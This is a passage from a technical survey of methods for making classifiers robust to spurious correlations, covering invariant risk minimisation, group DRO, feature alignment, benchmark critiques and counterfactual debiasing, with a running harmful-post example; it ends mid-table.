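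The name comes from the other version, which minimises the worst weighted sum of the risks. The weights add up to one, but some may be negative. With a weight of 2 on the second website and −1 on the first, the word rule's error is $2\times20\%-10\%=30\%$. This is also its error on a website where the word is right 70% of the time, so the calculation extrapolates the observed trend beyond the training data. The stable cue's error stays at 25%. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) penalises the standard deviation instead of the variance and gives a theory-based way to choose the penalty's strength.

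The equal-risk requirement differs from IRM's. Suppose the second website has more borderline posts, which nobody could label with confidence. A sound classifier then makes more errors there, although the same content still implies the same label probability. This classifier satisfies IRM's requirement, but V-REx penalises it and may make it worse on the easier website. If only the mix of inputs changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same, every feature satisfies IRM's requirement and IRM has no advantage over ERM. Risk extrapolation can still help by focusing training on the kinds of input that the network classifies badly.

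### Minimising the worst group's error

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ R_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$$

The weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one, so the method covers any mixture of the groups. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the groups can be arbitrary, but defines them by the spurious correlation when the aim is to remove a shortcut. In the worked example, the choice of groups determines the outcome.

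If the groups are the two websites, group DRO still produces a classifier that relies on the word, because predicting from the word has a worst error of 20% across the websites, compared with 25% for the stable cue. Reweighting the websites cannot change this, since the word is right 80% to 90% of the time in every mixture of them. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the solution of such a robust objective is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses.

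If the groups are the four combinations of label and word, group DRO does not select the rule that relies on the word. That rule mislabels every harmful post without the word and every harmless post with it, so its worst-group error is 100%. The stable cue has an error of 25% in all four groups, and no other rule based on the two cues has a lower worst-group error. This version needs no environments, but somebody must already suspect the word and record whether it appears in each training post. A program can do this for a word, but a visual cue may need human annotators.

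Large networks can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups. Minimising the highest group loss then has no more effect than minimising the average loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found that group DRO needed early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large weights to raise worst-group accuracy. Very noisy labels in a group also cause problems, because the method concentrates on the group with the highest loss even when that loss is unavoidable.

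### Aligning the features

Adversarial domain alignment tries to make the environments indistinguishable. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to identify the environment from the features, while training adjusts $\Phi$ to make it fail:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{D}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)-\mu\,L_{env}(D\circ\Phi)$$

$L_{env}$ is the discriminator's loss and $\mu$ sets its weight. If training succeeds, $\Phi(X)$ has the same distribution in every environment. The method comes from domain adaptation, where examples from the target environment have no class labels, so the first term covers only the labelled source environment.

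In the worked example, alignment does not stop the classifier from relying on the word. Both labels are equally common and the word is equally accurate for each, so it occurs in half the posts on either website. A discriminator given only the word therefore can't tell the websites apart better than chance. A representation containing only the word satisfies the alignment objective, and it gives a lower error than the stable cue.

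Alignment can also reduce accuracy when the frequency of the labels changes. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source where half the examples are positive and a target where 90% are. A classifier that is accurate on the source labels half the examples positive, and aligned features force it to do the same on the target. They say its accuracy there is at most 20%, but the maximum is actually 60%, because it can be right on the half it labels positive and on the tenth that are truly negative. Training on the source without alignment could do much better.

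Conditional alignment matches the distribution of features across environments separately within each label, so it needs class labels in every environment. It rejects the word, which occurs in 90% of harmful posts on one website and 80% on the other, and keeps the stable cue. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that it could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. Conditional alignment fails when the content itself varies. If the harmful posts on one website are more blatant, even a sound measure of harm has a different distribution among harmful posts on the two websites.

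| Method | Extra labels needed | Main assumption | Cue chosen in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Environment | The useful features imply the same label probability everywhere | Stable cue |
| Risk extrapolation | Environment | A sound classifier has the same risk everywhere | Stable cue |
| Group DRO over environments | Environment | Test data are a mixture of the training environments | Word |
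| Group DRO over label-and-word groups | Presence of the word | Test data contain the same groups in other proportions | Stable cue |
| Adversarial alignment | Environment | The useful features are distributed alike everywhere | Word |
| Conditional alignment | Environment | The useful features are distributed alike within each label | Stable cue |

### Too few environments

The example has one unstable cue and two environments. Real posts contain many unstable cues, and IRM can then fail even with unlimited data from each environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which the label shifts the average value of every feature. The shift is the same in every environment for the invariant features but varies between environments for $d_e$ others. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM with a linear representation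 finds the best invariant classifier when the number of environments exceeds $d_e$. With $d_e$ or fewer environments, IRM generally chooses a classifier that uses unstable features, because such a classifier can satisfy the constraint with a lower loss.

Unstable features can compensate for each other. Suppose two slang terms give scores with the same amount of noise. On the first website, the label shifts the first score by 2 and the second by 1, and on the second website it shifts them by 1 and 2. Neither score is stable, but their sum shifts by 3 on both websites, so invariant risk minimization (IRM) cannot rule it out. A third website where the shifts had a different total would show that the sum is unstable too. Each unstable feature adds a weight that training can adjust, while each environment adds only one equation that the weights must satisfy.

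Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee for the linear case, which also requires the number of environments to grow with the number of dimensions. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Those experiments had few unstable features, and Colored MNIST had only one. An image-text encoder may output hundreds of numbers, and nobody knows how many unstable features those numbers contain.

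Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear classifier whose IRMv1 penalty is almost the same as the ideal classifier's. It uses only the invariant features inside regions around each training environment that contain almost all of that environment's examples. Outside these regions it uses every feature, as ERM would. This difference has little effect on the penalty because the share of training examples outside the regions shrinks exponentially as $d_e$, the dimension of the unstable features, grows. However, almost all examples from a sufficiently different test environment fall outside the regions. If the unstable features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the classifier is wrong on more than about 97% of examples.

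The proof shows that such a classifier exists, so a low IRM objective does not in general guarantee good performance far from the training data. It does not show that gradient-based training would find that classifier, and on Colored MNIST training evidently found a better one. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to risk extrapolation and similar objectives. They add that if the training environments did cover the whole range of possible shifts, ERM or group DRO could be expected to work as well.

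### A penalty that checks too little

IRMv1 has a weakness that more environments do not cure. The full constraint compares label probabilities for every feature value, whereas the penalty only checks whether multiplying all the scores by one number would help. Kamath and colleagues show the consequence with two binary cues, as in the worked example, and squared loss. They code the cues and the label as $+1$ or $-1$ and consider scores of the form $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the stable cue and $x_2$ the word. Let $a$ be the stable cue's correlation with the label, or twice its accuracy minus one. If the penalty is zero in two environments where the word's accuracy differs, then

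$$2a\,w_1w_2=w_2$$

One way to satisfy this is $w_2=0$, which ignores the word. The other is

$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

which exists only if $a^2>\tfrac12$, so only if the stable cue is right more than about 85% of the time. At 75%, as in the example and in Colored MNIST, the second solution does not exist and IRMv1 works as intended. With logistic loss, the problem starts at about 92%.

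In their main illustration, the stable cue is right 90% of the time, while the word is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The strict form of IRMv1, with an unlimited $\lambda$, relies on the word more than ERM does. When the word's accuracy falls to 10% at test time, IRMv1 has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the true invariant predictor. All three still follow the stable cue whenever the cues disagree, so their accuracy is identical and the losses differ only because of the models' confidence. Additional training environments do not help if the word is right more than 72% of the time in all of them.

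Real networks failed less severely than predicted. On a Colored MNIST task with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although a network that processed shape and colour separately came closer to the predicted failure.

Fixing the weight at 1 also makes IRMv1 sensitive to the scale of the true weights. In *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) compared IRMv1 with ERM on four versions of a linear regression task. IRMv1 did better on all four when the true weights were similar in size to the fixed weight, and worse on all four when they were much smaller.

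Sampling noise limits how large $\lambda$ can be. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the strict form of IRMv1 finds the right predictor, then changed the cues' accuracies by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. No useful predictor was exactly invariant any more, and the method returned zero for every input, though a moderate $\lambda$ still worked. The penalty must therefore be strong enough to outweigh the word's advantage in training but weak enough to tolerate noise, and the training data do not directly show which values of $\lambda$ meet both conditions.

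### Features that identify the environment

IRM compares label probabilities only for feature values that occur in more than one environment. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that a network can exploit this. Suppose every picture carries its website's watermark, and 90% of the posts on the first website are harmful but 10% on the second. A classifier that reads the watermark and predicts the website's more common label is right 90% of the time. It also fully satisfies IRM's constraint, because each watermark occurs on only one website and so there are no label probabilities to compare.

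Guo and colleagues tested this with a variant of Colored MNIST in which the digits' colours reveal the environment and class proportions differ between environments. IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once the cues linking colour, environment and label were stronger than the link between shape and label. Balancing the classes within each environment did not solve the problem. They then combined IRM with conditional alignment, which forces the features of each class to overlap across environments, and accuracy on this task improved considerably. Like conditional alignment itself, the combined method assumes that the content within each label is distributed the same way across environments.

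### Where IRM has an advantage

The critiques leave room for cases where IRM works. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tries to identify them by comparing how much data ERM and IRM need. If only the distribution of inputs changes, both methods approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. If a hidden confounder or an effect of the label creates the spurious correlation, ERM remains biased even with infinite data, while IRM approaches the right solution. The number of examples IRM needs grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the slack allowed in its constraint.

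Ahuja and colleagues confirmed this pattern on four versions of Colored MNIST. IRM did much better than ERM on the three versions with a confounder, an anti-causal colour or both, and about as well as ERM on the one where only the input distribution shifted. Their guarantee covers linear and polynomial models and requires on the order of $n^p$ environments, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions and $p$ is the degree of the polynomial. The objection that IRM needs many environments therefore still applies.

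Information-bottleneck variants of IRM add a penalty on the amount of information in the representation, so that among classifiers with equal loss that satisfy the constraint, training selects the one with fewer features. This helps when the stable cue is sufficient by itself and the word adds nothing. It is less useful when the unstable cues reduce the training loss, as the sum of the two slang scores does. Removing them then raises that loss, so whether training discards them depends on the strength of the information penalty.

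### Datasets without environment labels

The most immediate obstacle for multimodal classifiers is that most datasets do not record environments. A collection of captioned images usually comes as one pool, without recording which website, year or community each pair came from. IRM, risk extrapolation and both forms of alignment require this information.

Splitting the pool of posts at random does not create environments that differ, just as it did not for the shuffled MNIST digits. Splitting by a recorded variable creates real differences but can also destroy the invariance, as Arjovsky and colleagues warn. Suppose someone divides posts by how many users reported them. Harmful posts attract more reports, so the same content is more likely to be labelled "harmful" in the heavily reported half. The stable relationship between content and label then appears to vary across environments, and IRM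 would penalise a classifier for relying on it.

Even when a dataset records the source of each example, the sources may be unsuitable as environments. If genuine captions come from news agencies and false ones from a fact-checking site, each source contains only one label. Any trace of the source, such as a watermark or a house style, then predicts the label perfectly and satisfies IRM's constraint. Each environment needs to contain both labels, and the unstable cues have to vary between environments. Some researchers therefore construct artificial environments from the training data.

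## Tests of causal features and invariance methods on images and tables

Each experiment below uses a single modality, mostly images or tables and in one case text. The results are still relevant to multimodal classifiers because the training objectives described above work the same way whether the features come from one encoder or several. With tables, researchers can also pick out the causes of the label by hand, which they cannot do with images and captions. If causal features chosen this way do not improve robustness, better methods of recovering them from images and text are unlikely to be enough. However, these experiments cannot show how a method handles a shortcut that pairs a word in the text with an object in the image.

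### Equal tuning for every method

Before 2020, researchers tested methods for unseen environments on different datasets, with different networks and tuning, so their scores were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested ERM and eight alternatives under one protocol, DomainBed. The alternatives included IRM, two forms of adversarial alignment, and group DRO with environments as the groups, the version that keeps the word in the worked example. The seven image datasets included Colored MNIST, wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) and a mix of photographs, cartoons and other styles (PACS).

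For each dataset they hid one environment, trained on the others, and repeated this until every environment had served as the test. Each method got 20 random hyperparameter settings per test environment. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, which took 45,900 networks. They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- Choose the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
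- Leave out one training environment at a time, choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted ones, and retrain on all of them.
- Choose the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, because it uses data that a method for unseen environments should not have.

The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy in per cent.

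| Settings chosen on | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven: ERM | All seven: IRM | All seven: group DRO | All seven: best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Omitted training environment | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 |
| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, against 84.5% before. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

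Colored MNIST is the exception, but only under the third rule, where IRM leads by almost 12 points. (These scores average over every choice of test environment, so they are not comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% reported earlier.) The lead disappears under the first rule. Held-out examples from the training environments have the same link between colour and label as the training data, so networks that use colour score well on them. The search therefore probably picks the IRM networks that the penalty affected least.

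On the other six datasets, choosing the settings with test data does not help IRM, which averages 69.0% to ERM's 70.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in these datasets the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to which image. If so, IRM has no theoretical advantage either.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) describes two ways these algorithms failed. Many made features invariant across the training environments but not in unseen ones. Others increased invariance everywhere but made the features less useful in the unseen environment.

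### Image results after large-scale pretraining

Scores on the DomainBed datasets have risen substantially since 2020, mostly in work that starts from CLIP or a similar model. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked how much of the rise comes from the pretrained model. Before any further training, they measured the similarity between CLIP's vector for each test image and its vector for the correct label, written as "a photo of a" followed by the class. This similarity strongly predicted whether a classifier would label the image correctly after fine-tuning on other environments. The presence of a similar-looking picture in the pretraining data was a much weaker predictor.

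They then split five DomainBed datasets at a score of 0.21. Recent methods did very well on images above the threshold, and some beat a model trained on the target environment. All the methods did poorly on images below it, where CLIPood, a recent method, scored slightly lower than a combination of older ones.

The low-scoring images are by construction those that are hard for CLIP, so low accuracy on them is expected, but training on several environments did little to improve it. Wrong labels do not fully explain this, because Teterwak and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring images, where mislabelling was most common. However, many of the recent methods work by keeping the network close to its pretrained state, so the result is stronger evidence about them than about IRM.

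The newest positive result comes from relaxing invariance. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) prove that requiring features to have the same distribution within each label across more environments can only reduce the information they carry about the label. This loss is harmless if the information comes from a shortcut, but global invariance also removes cues that are reliable in most environments and fail in one.

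Nguyen and colleagues use a network with several small expert networks and a router that sets how much weight each expert gets for a given image. Training aligns an expert's features only across the environments that rely on that expert. They report that this method consistently outperformed strong baselines on DomainBed. In another test, with a fixed training budget, adding environments first raised and then lowered the accuracy of a method that enforces invariance across all environments, while their own method showed no similar drop.

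Such gains are still difficult to compare across papers. *Moment Alignment* (2025), which introduces another method, tries five hyperparameter settings instead of 20 and chooses among them using test-environment data for its main results. It argues that this is realistic because few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on some target data. That may be true, but the Colored MNIST scores above show that choosing settings on test data can by itself change which method scores best.

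### Causal features in sixteen tables

Nastl and Hardt tested the causal hypothesis more directly, by choosing the features themselves. Their 16 classification tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each has natural environments such as different groups of people. For every task they consulted existing research and sorted the columns into these sets:

- Causal features almost certainly influence the label, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue.
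- Arguably causal features include all of the above, plus those that plausibly influence the label even if the label may also influence them.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the label.

In the diabetes task, for example, the model must use 25 features to predict whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis in a racial group absent from training. Only four features count as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking are among the 17 arguably causal ones, because they affect the risk of diabetes but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke are anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely. Health insurance is also anti-causal, because the cost of treatment encourages people to get it.

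Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each feature set, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, with 50 tuning trials per method. They chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the best accuracy both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with only the causal features came last.

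Using only causal features lowered accuracy without making it more stable. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between training and test environments with all features than with causal features alone. The drop was smaller with causal features in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model using them gave everyone the more common label. In seven of the 16 tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

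Adding anti-causal features improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks that had them. This is surprising because, when used alone, these features were no better than a constant guess in-distribution, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out-of-distribution. One possible reason is that evidence too weak to change a prediction alone can change it when combined with other evidence. For example, if a sign of disease raises the probability from 10% to 30%, the predicted label is still "healthy", but together with other risk factors it can push the probability above 50%.

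IRM and similar methods need at least two training environments with enough data, which eight of the tasks provide. Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, risk extrapolation, an information-bottleneck version of IRM and two other causally motivated methods. None improved on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. Their accuracy was typically between that of standard models trained on the causal features and those trained on the arguably causal features. The causally motivated methods may have found a similar set of features by themselves, or they may just have had little predictive power.

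Algorithms that search for causes in the data did no better. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, returned causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

Since experts can misjudge whether a feature is causal, Nastl and Hardt also dropped or added single features and tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets clearly beat the full feature set only in the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so including a causal feature reduced robustness in this task.

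Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these, not that the theory is wrong. The diabetes task is consistent with this, because four columns are far from a complete list of the causes of diabetes. The causal mechanism can also change from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. The minimax result concerns the worst possible shift, so a moderate natural shift does not test it.

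They offer a simple explanation for why using all features works well. If the environments differ only in how often each kind of input occurs, the same classifier is best in all of them, so it makes sense to approximate it using every available column. They also name tasks where causal methods might do better, such as predicting deaths in a hospital that changes its information system.

### Hidden confounders that shift

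In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute these results to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. The causal guarantee does not hold under such a shift, as in the earlier example of a new website with more hostile threads.

They measure a classifier's success by the mutual information $I(Y;\hat Y)$ between the label and the prediction. This is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if the two are independent. With $\Phi$ for the features the classifier extracts and $E$ for the environment, their decomposition can be written as

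$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\Phi;Y\mid E)-I(\Phi;Y\mid\hat Y)+\tfrac12\big[I(\Phi;E)-I(\Phi;E\mid Y)+I(Y;E)-I(Y;E\mid\Phi)\big]$$

The first term, conditional informativeness, is the information the features contain about the label within an environment. The second is information in the features that the final prediction does not use. The terms in brackets measure how much the environments differ in their features, in their features for a given label, in how often each label occurs, and in the label for given features. Adversarial alignment can make predictions less informative because it reduces $I(\Phi;E)$, which has a plus sign.

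Reddy and colleagues argue that the bracket vanishes when a hidden confounder affects both features and label, as long as the features are all causes of the label or all effects of it. In that case, a classifier should learn what predicts the label within each environment and use all of that information, instead of learning one invariant rule.

The decomposition is exact, but this further step does not hold in general. Half the bracket equals the difference between how much the features reveal about the label overall and how much they reveal within environments. Suppose a hidden factor makes every post on one of two websites harmful and every post on the other harmless, and also determines the watermark. The watermark then predicts the label perfectly overall but adds nothing within either website, so the bracket is not zero. On the tables that Reddy and colleagues studied, however, the bracket's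 terms often nearly cancelled.

Their explanation of why extra columns help does not depend on that step. A feature that neither causes the label nor results from it can still be a proxy for the hidden confounder. For example, annotators might label the same borderline content harmful 80% of the time in hostile threads and 30% of the time in calm ones. If hostile threads make up 20% of the first website and 60% of the second, that content is labelled harmful 40% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, and a classifier that uses only content learns the wrong answer for the second.

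The data might also include a proxy, such as the tone of the replies, that identifies the type of thread correctly 90% of the time. A classifier trained on the first website will then label these posts harmful when the proxy indicates a hostile thread.

| Features used | First website | Second website, proxy still 90% right | Second website, proxy only 10% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 60% | 40% | 40% |
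| Content and proxy | 68% | 71% | 29% |

With a reliable proxy, accuracy on the second website rises from 40% to 71%. But the telltale word was also a proxy for the hostile thread, and the last column shows what happens if its meaning changes. A non-causal feature may therefore be a useful proxy or a shortcut, depending on whether its link to the hidden confounder is stable.

Reddy and colleagues tested ERM, group DRO, IRM and risk extrapolation on eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Boosted trees (XGBoost) and the plain neural network both use ERM.

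| Method | In-distribution, all features | OOD, causal | OOD, arguably causal | OOD, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, boosted trees | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| ERM, neural network | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Slides for the 2026 conference version, *When Shifts Happen*, also give higher OOD averages of 80.9% for the neural network and 79.6% for group DRO, with IRM at 65.5%. The methods rank in the same order.

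These scores average over five random hyperparameter settings, which disadvantages IRM and risk extrapolation because both depend heavily on the strength of their penalty. Nastl and Hardt tuned every method and still found no advantage for these two, so the lack of tuning does not fully explain the result. In the table, using all features beat using the causal set with every method, but the arguably causal set did slightly better than all features with three of the five, so the advice to use every column needs qualifying.

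There is less direct evidence that hidden confounding is the cause. Reddy and colleagues found all the kinds of shift that a changing confounder would produce, but a change in the mechanism could produce them too. In the food stamps task, for example, each state has its own eligibility rules. Some of their estimates are also implausibly large. For diabetes, they estimated the information that the environment adds about the label, given the features, at 2.13, although a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit.

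Their explanation reconciles causal theory with the results on tables, but it does not support training on causal features alone. If hidden confounders shift, the practical response is to collect good proxies for them. For an image-text classifier, this could mean keeping a post's date or surrounding thread, after checking that their relation to the label is stable.

### Benchmarks that cannot reveal a shortcut

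The other main response is to question the tests. On many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found the same pattern in image classifiers facing gradual changes to their inputs, and attributed larger models' better OOD accuracy to their better in-distribution accuracy. If shortcuts did serious harm on these benchmarks, the models that exploit them most should instead have higher in-distribution accuracy and lower OOD accuracy.

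Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, show mathematically that a benchmark can reveal the benefit of causal features only if the correlation between non-causal features and the label reverses in the test data or becomes much weaker relative to the noise. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

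In the worked example, if the word's accuracy falls only to 80% at test, the word rule still beats the stable cue. The benchmark then shows accuracy on the line, meaning that the rule that is more accurate on the training distribution is also more accurate at test. If the word's accuracy falls to 10%, the stable cue does better. The spurious correlation changes in both tests, but removing it would improve accuracy only in the second.

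Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to leading datasets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They found that most still show accuracy on the line, and they call these benchmarks misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit included datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another widely used collection. The article contrasts these datasets with one of X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung. Many of the positive scans show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients.

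An average over a test set can also hide groups of examples on which models with better in-distribution accuracy do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched for such groups and found them across widely used benchmarks. Some contained more than half of the out-of-distribution examples. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports one case in which chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity.

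A search designed to find negative relations will turn up some by chance, but the groups this one found were semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that a negative relation can also arise without a shortcut, from the combination of noisy data and irrelevant features alone.

This argument weakens the case against invariance methods. DomainBed's averages mostly come from shifts where removing a shortcut could not have helped much, so we cannot conclude from them that IRM fails when a shortcut reverses. The same may be true of the 16 tables, where the feature sets that were more accurate in-distribution were also more accurate out-of-distribution. But a benchmark that is misspecified for studying shortcuts can still represent the shift a particular classifier will face, and in that case ERM is the sensible choice.

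A better benchmark also leaves the problem of choosing settings unsolved. Validation on training environments works when accuracy is on the line, because the model that does best in those environments also does best elsewhere. When a shortcut reverses, that validation favours the wrong model, as it did on Colored MNIST. IRM is therefore hardest to tune without target data under the conditions where it has most to offer.

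Recent experiments with reversed shortcuts support the more favourable view of IRM. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested it on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created each shortcut as an effect of the label, through a hidden confounder, or by selecting which examples to include. The label-effect and selection shortcuts agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test. The confounded shortcut also reversed at test. Both methods trained only a linear classifier on a frozen text encoder.

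IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It lost 2.2 to 11.7 points in-distribution, as expected when a model gives up a useful cue. However, a total reversal is the most favourable test for IRM, and its advantage can be much smaller. On a version of Colored MNIST in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM scored 72% to ERM's 69% with 500 training examples, and 91% to ERM's 90% with 2,000.

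Grunenwald and colleagues also built their environments so that the shortcut varied between them. They cite earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but helped more when researchers constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

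## Subtracting the influence of a single modality

Counterfactual inference needs only one pool of training data, whereas IRM and related methods need data from several environments. However, someone has to decide in advance which modality is likely to mislead the classifier. The classifier trains on the unaltered, biased data, with an extra branch that receives only the suspect modality. At test time, the method estimates how much that modality alone contributed to each answer and subtracts that contribution.

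Niu, Tang and colleagues developed the method, called CF-VQA, for visual question answering in *Counterfactual VQA* (2020). There, the suspect modality is the question. Sun, Wang and colleagues adapted it to opinion videos in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2022). In their version, called CLUE, the suspect modality is the transcript of the speech.

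### Total, direct and indirect effects

Both methods split an effect according to the path it takes through a causal graph. In CLUE's graph, the text $T$ influences the prediction $Y$ along two paths. One goes straight from $T$ to $Y$. The other goes through $M$, a representation that the network computes from the text, audio and video together. Let $Y_{t,m}$ be the score of a class when the text is $t$ and the representation is $m$, and let an asterisk mark the value when the input is withheld. The total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and total indirect effect (TIE) are

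$$TE = Y_{t,m}-Y_{t^*,m^*},\qquad NDE = Y_{t,m^*}-Y_{t^*,m^*}$$

$$TIE = TE-NDE = Y_{t,m}-Y_{t,m^*}$$

The total effect is the change in the score when the classifier receives all of its input instead of none. The natural direct effect is the change when only the direct path receives the text, while $M$ keeps the value it has without any input. Subtracting the natural direct effect from the total effect gives the total indirect effect, and the classifier predicts the class for which this is largest. The term $Y_{t,m^*}$ is counterfactual because the text is present on one path and missing on the other, which no real video could produce.

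CF-VQA uses the same definitions but adds a direct path from the image to the answer. These graphs describe how a classifier computes its answer, whereas the graphs in the section on causal theory describe how the world produces the data. Any network with these branches can therefore perform the subtraction. The method also makes an assumption about the data, namely that the direct path carries the shortcut and the indirect path carries the sound evidence.

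### Branches, dummy values and losses

CF-VQA has a question branch, an image branch and a branch that receives both. For each candidate answer they output the scores $z_q$, $z_v$ and $z_k$, which a function $h$ fuses into one. Niu and colleagues tried two functions. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, they are

$$h_{SUM}=\log\sigma(z_q+z_v+z_k),\qquad h_{HM}=\log\frac{Z}{1+Z}\ \text{ with }\ Z=\sigma(z_q)\,\sigma(z_v)\,\sigma(z_k)$$

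A network cannot process a missing input, so a learned number $c$ replaces the output of each blocked branch. It is the same for every answer, which corresponds to a uniform distribution over the answers. The final score of an answer is $h(z_q,z_v,z_k)-h(z_q,c,c)$.

Training works as follows:

1. Compute the three branch scores and the fused score for each labelled example.
2. Add up the cross-entropy losses of the fused score, the question branch and the image branch, and update the branches.
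3. Update $c$ alone, so that the answer probabilities with only the question branch active come close to those from the full score. If $c$ is extremely large or small, the counterfactual score is nearly the same for every answer and the subtraction removes nothing.

When a question's wording gives the answer away, the question branch also leaves little gradient for the other branches, so they learn mostly from the remaining questions. Two earlier methods, RUBi and Learned-Mixin, rely on this effect and discard the question branch after training.

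CLUE adds a small text model to an existing sentiment network and fuses their outputs as $\log\sigma(Y_t+Y_m)$. A trainable vector, shared by all examples, replaces $Y_m$ in the counterfactual score. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,CE(Y_{t,m},y)+\beta\,CE(Y_{t,m^*},y)+\gamma\,KL(Y_{t,m^*},Y_{t,m})$$

where $CE$ is cross-entropy, $y$ is the correct label and $KL$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. At test time, a number $\tau$ sets the strength of the subtraction:

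$$\text{score}=Y_{t,m}-\tau\,Y_{t,m^*}$$

Setting $\tau=0$ gives the full score, and $\tau=1$ gives the total indirect effect. Sun and colleagues searched values of $\tau$ from 0 to 2.5.

### A worked case

Suppose a speaker praises a film, but the word "movie" appeared mostly with negative opinions in the training data, as it did in MOSEI, one of CLUE's two datasets. The text model scores "negative" highest, while the multimodal branch detects the smile and the excited voice. Let the dummy value be 0 and $\tau=1$.

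| Class | Text | Multimodal | Full score | Counterfactual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
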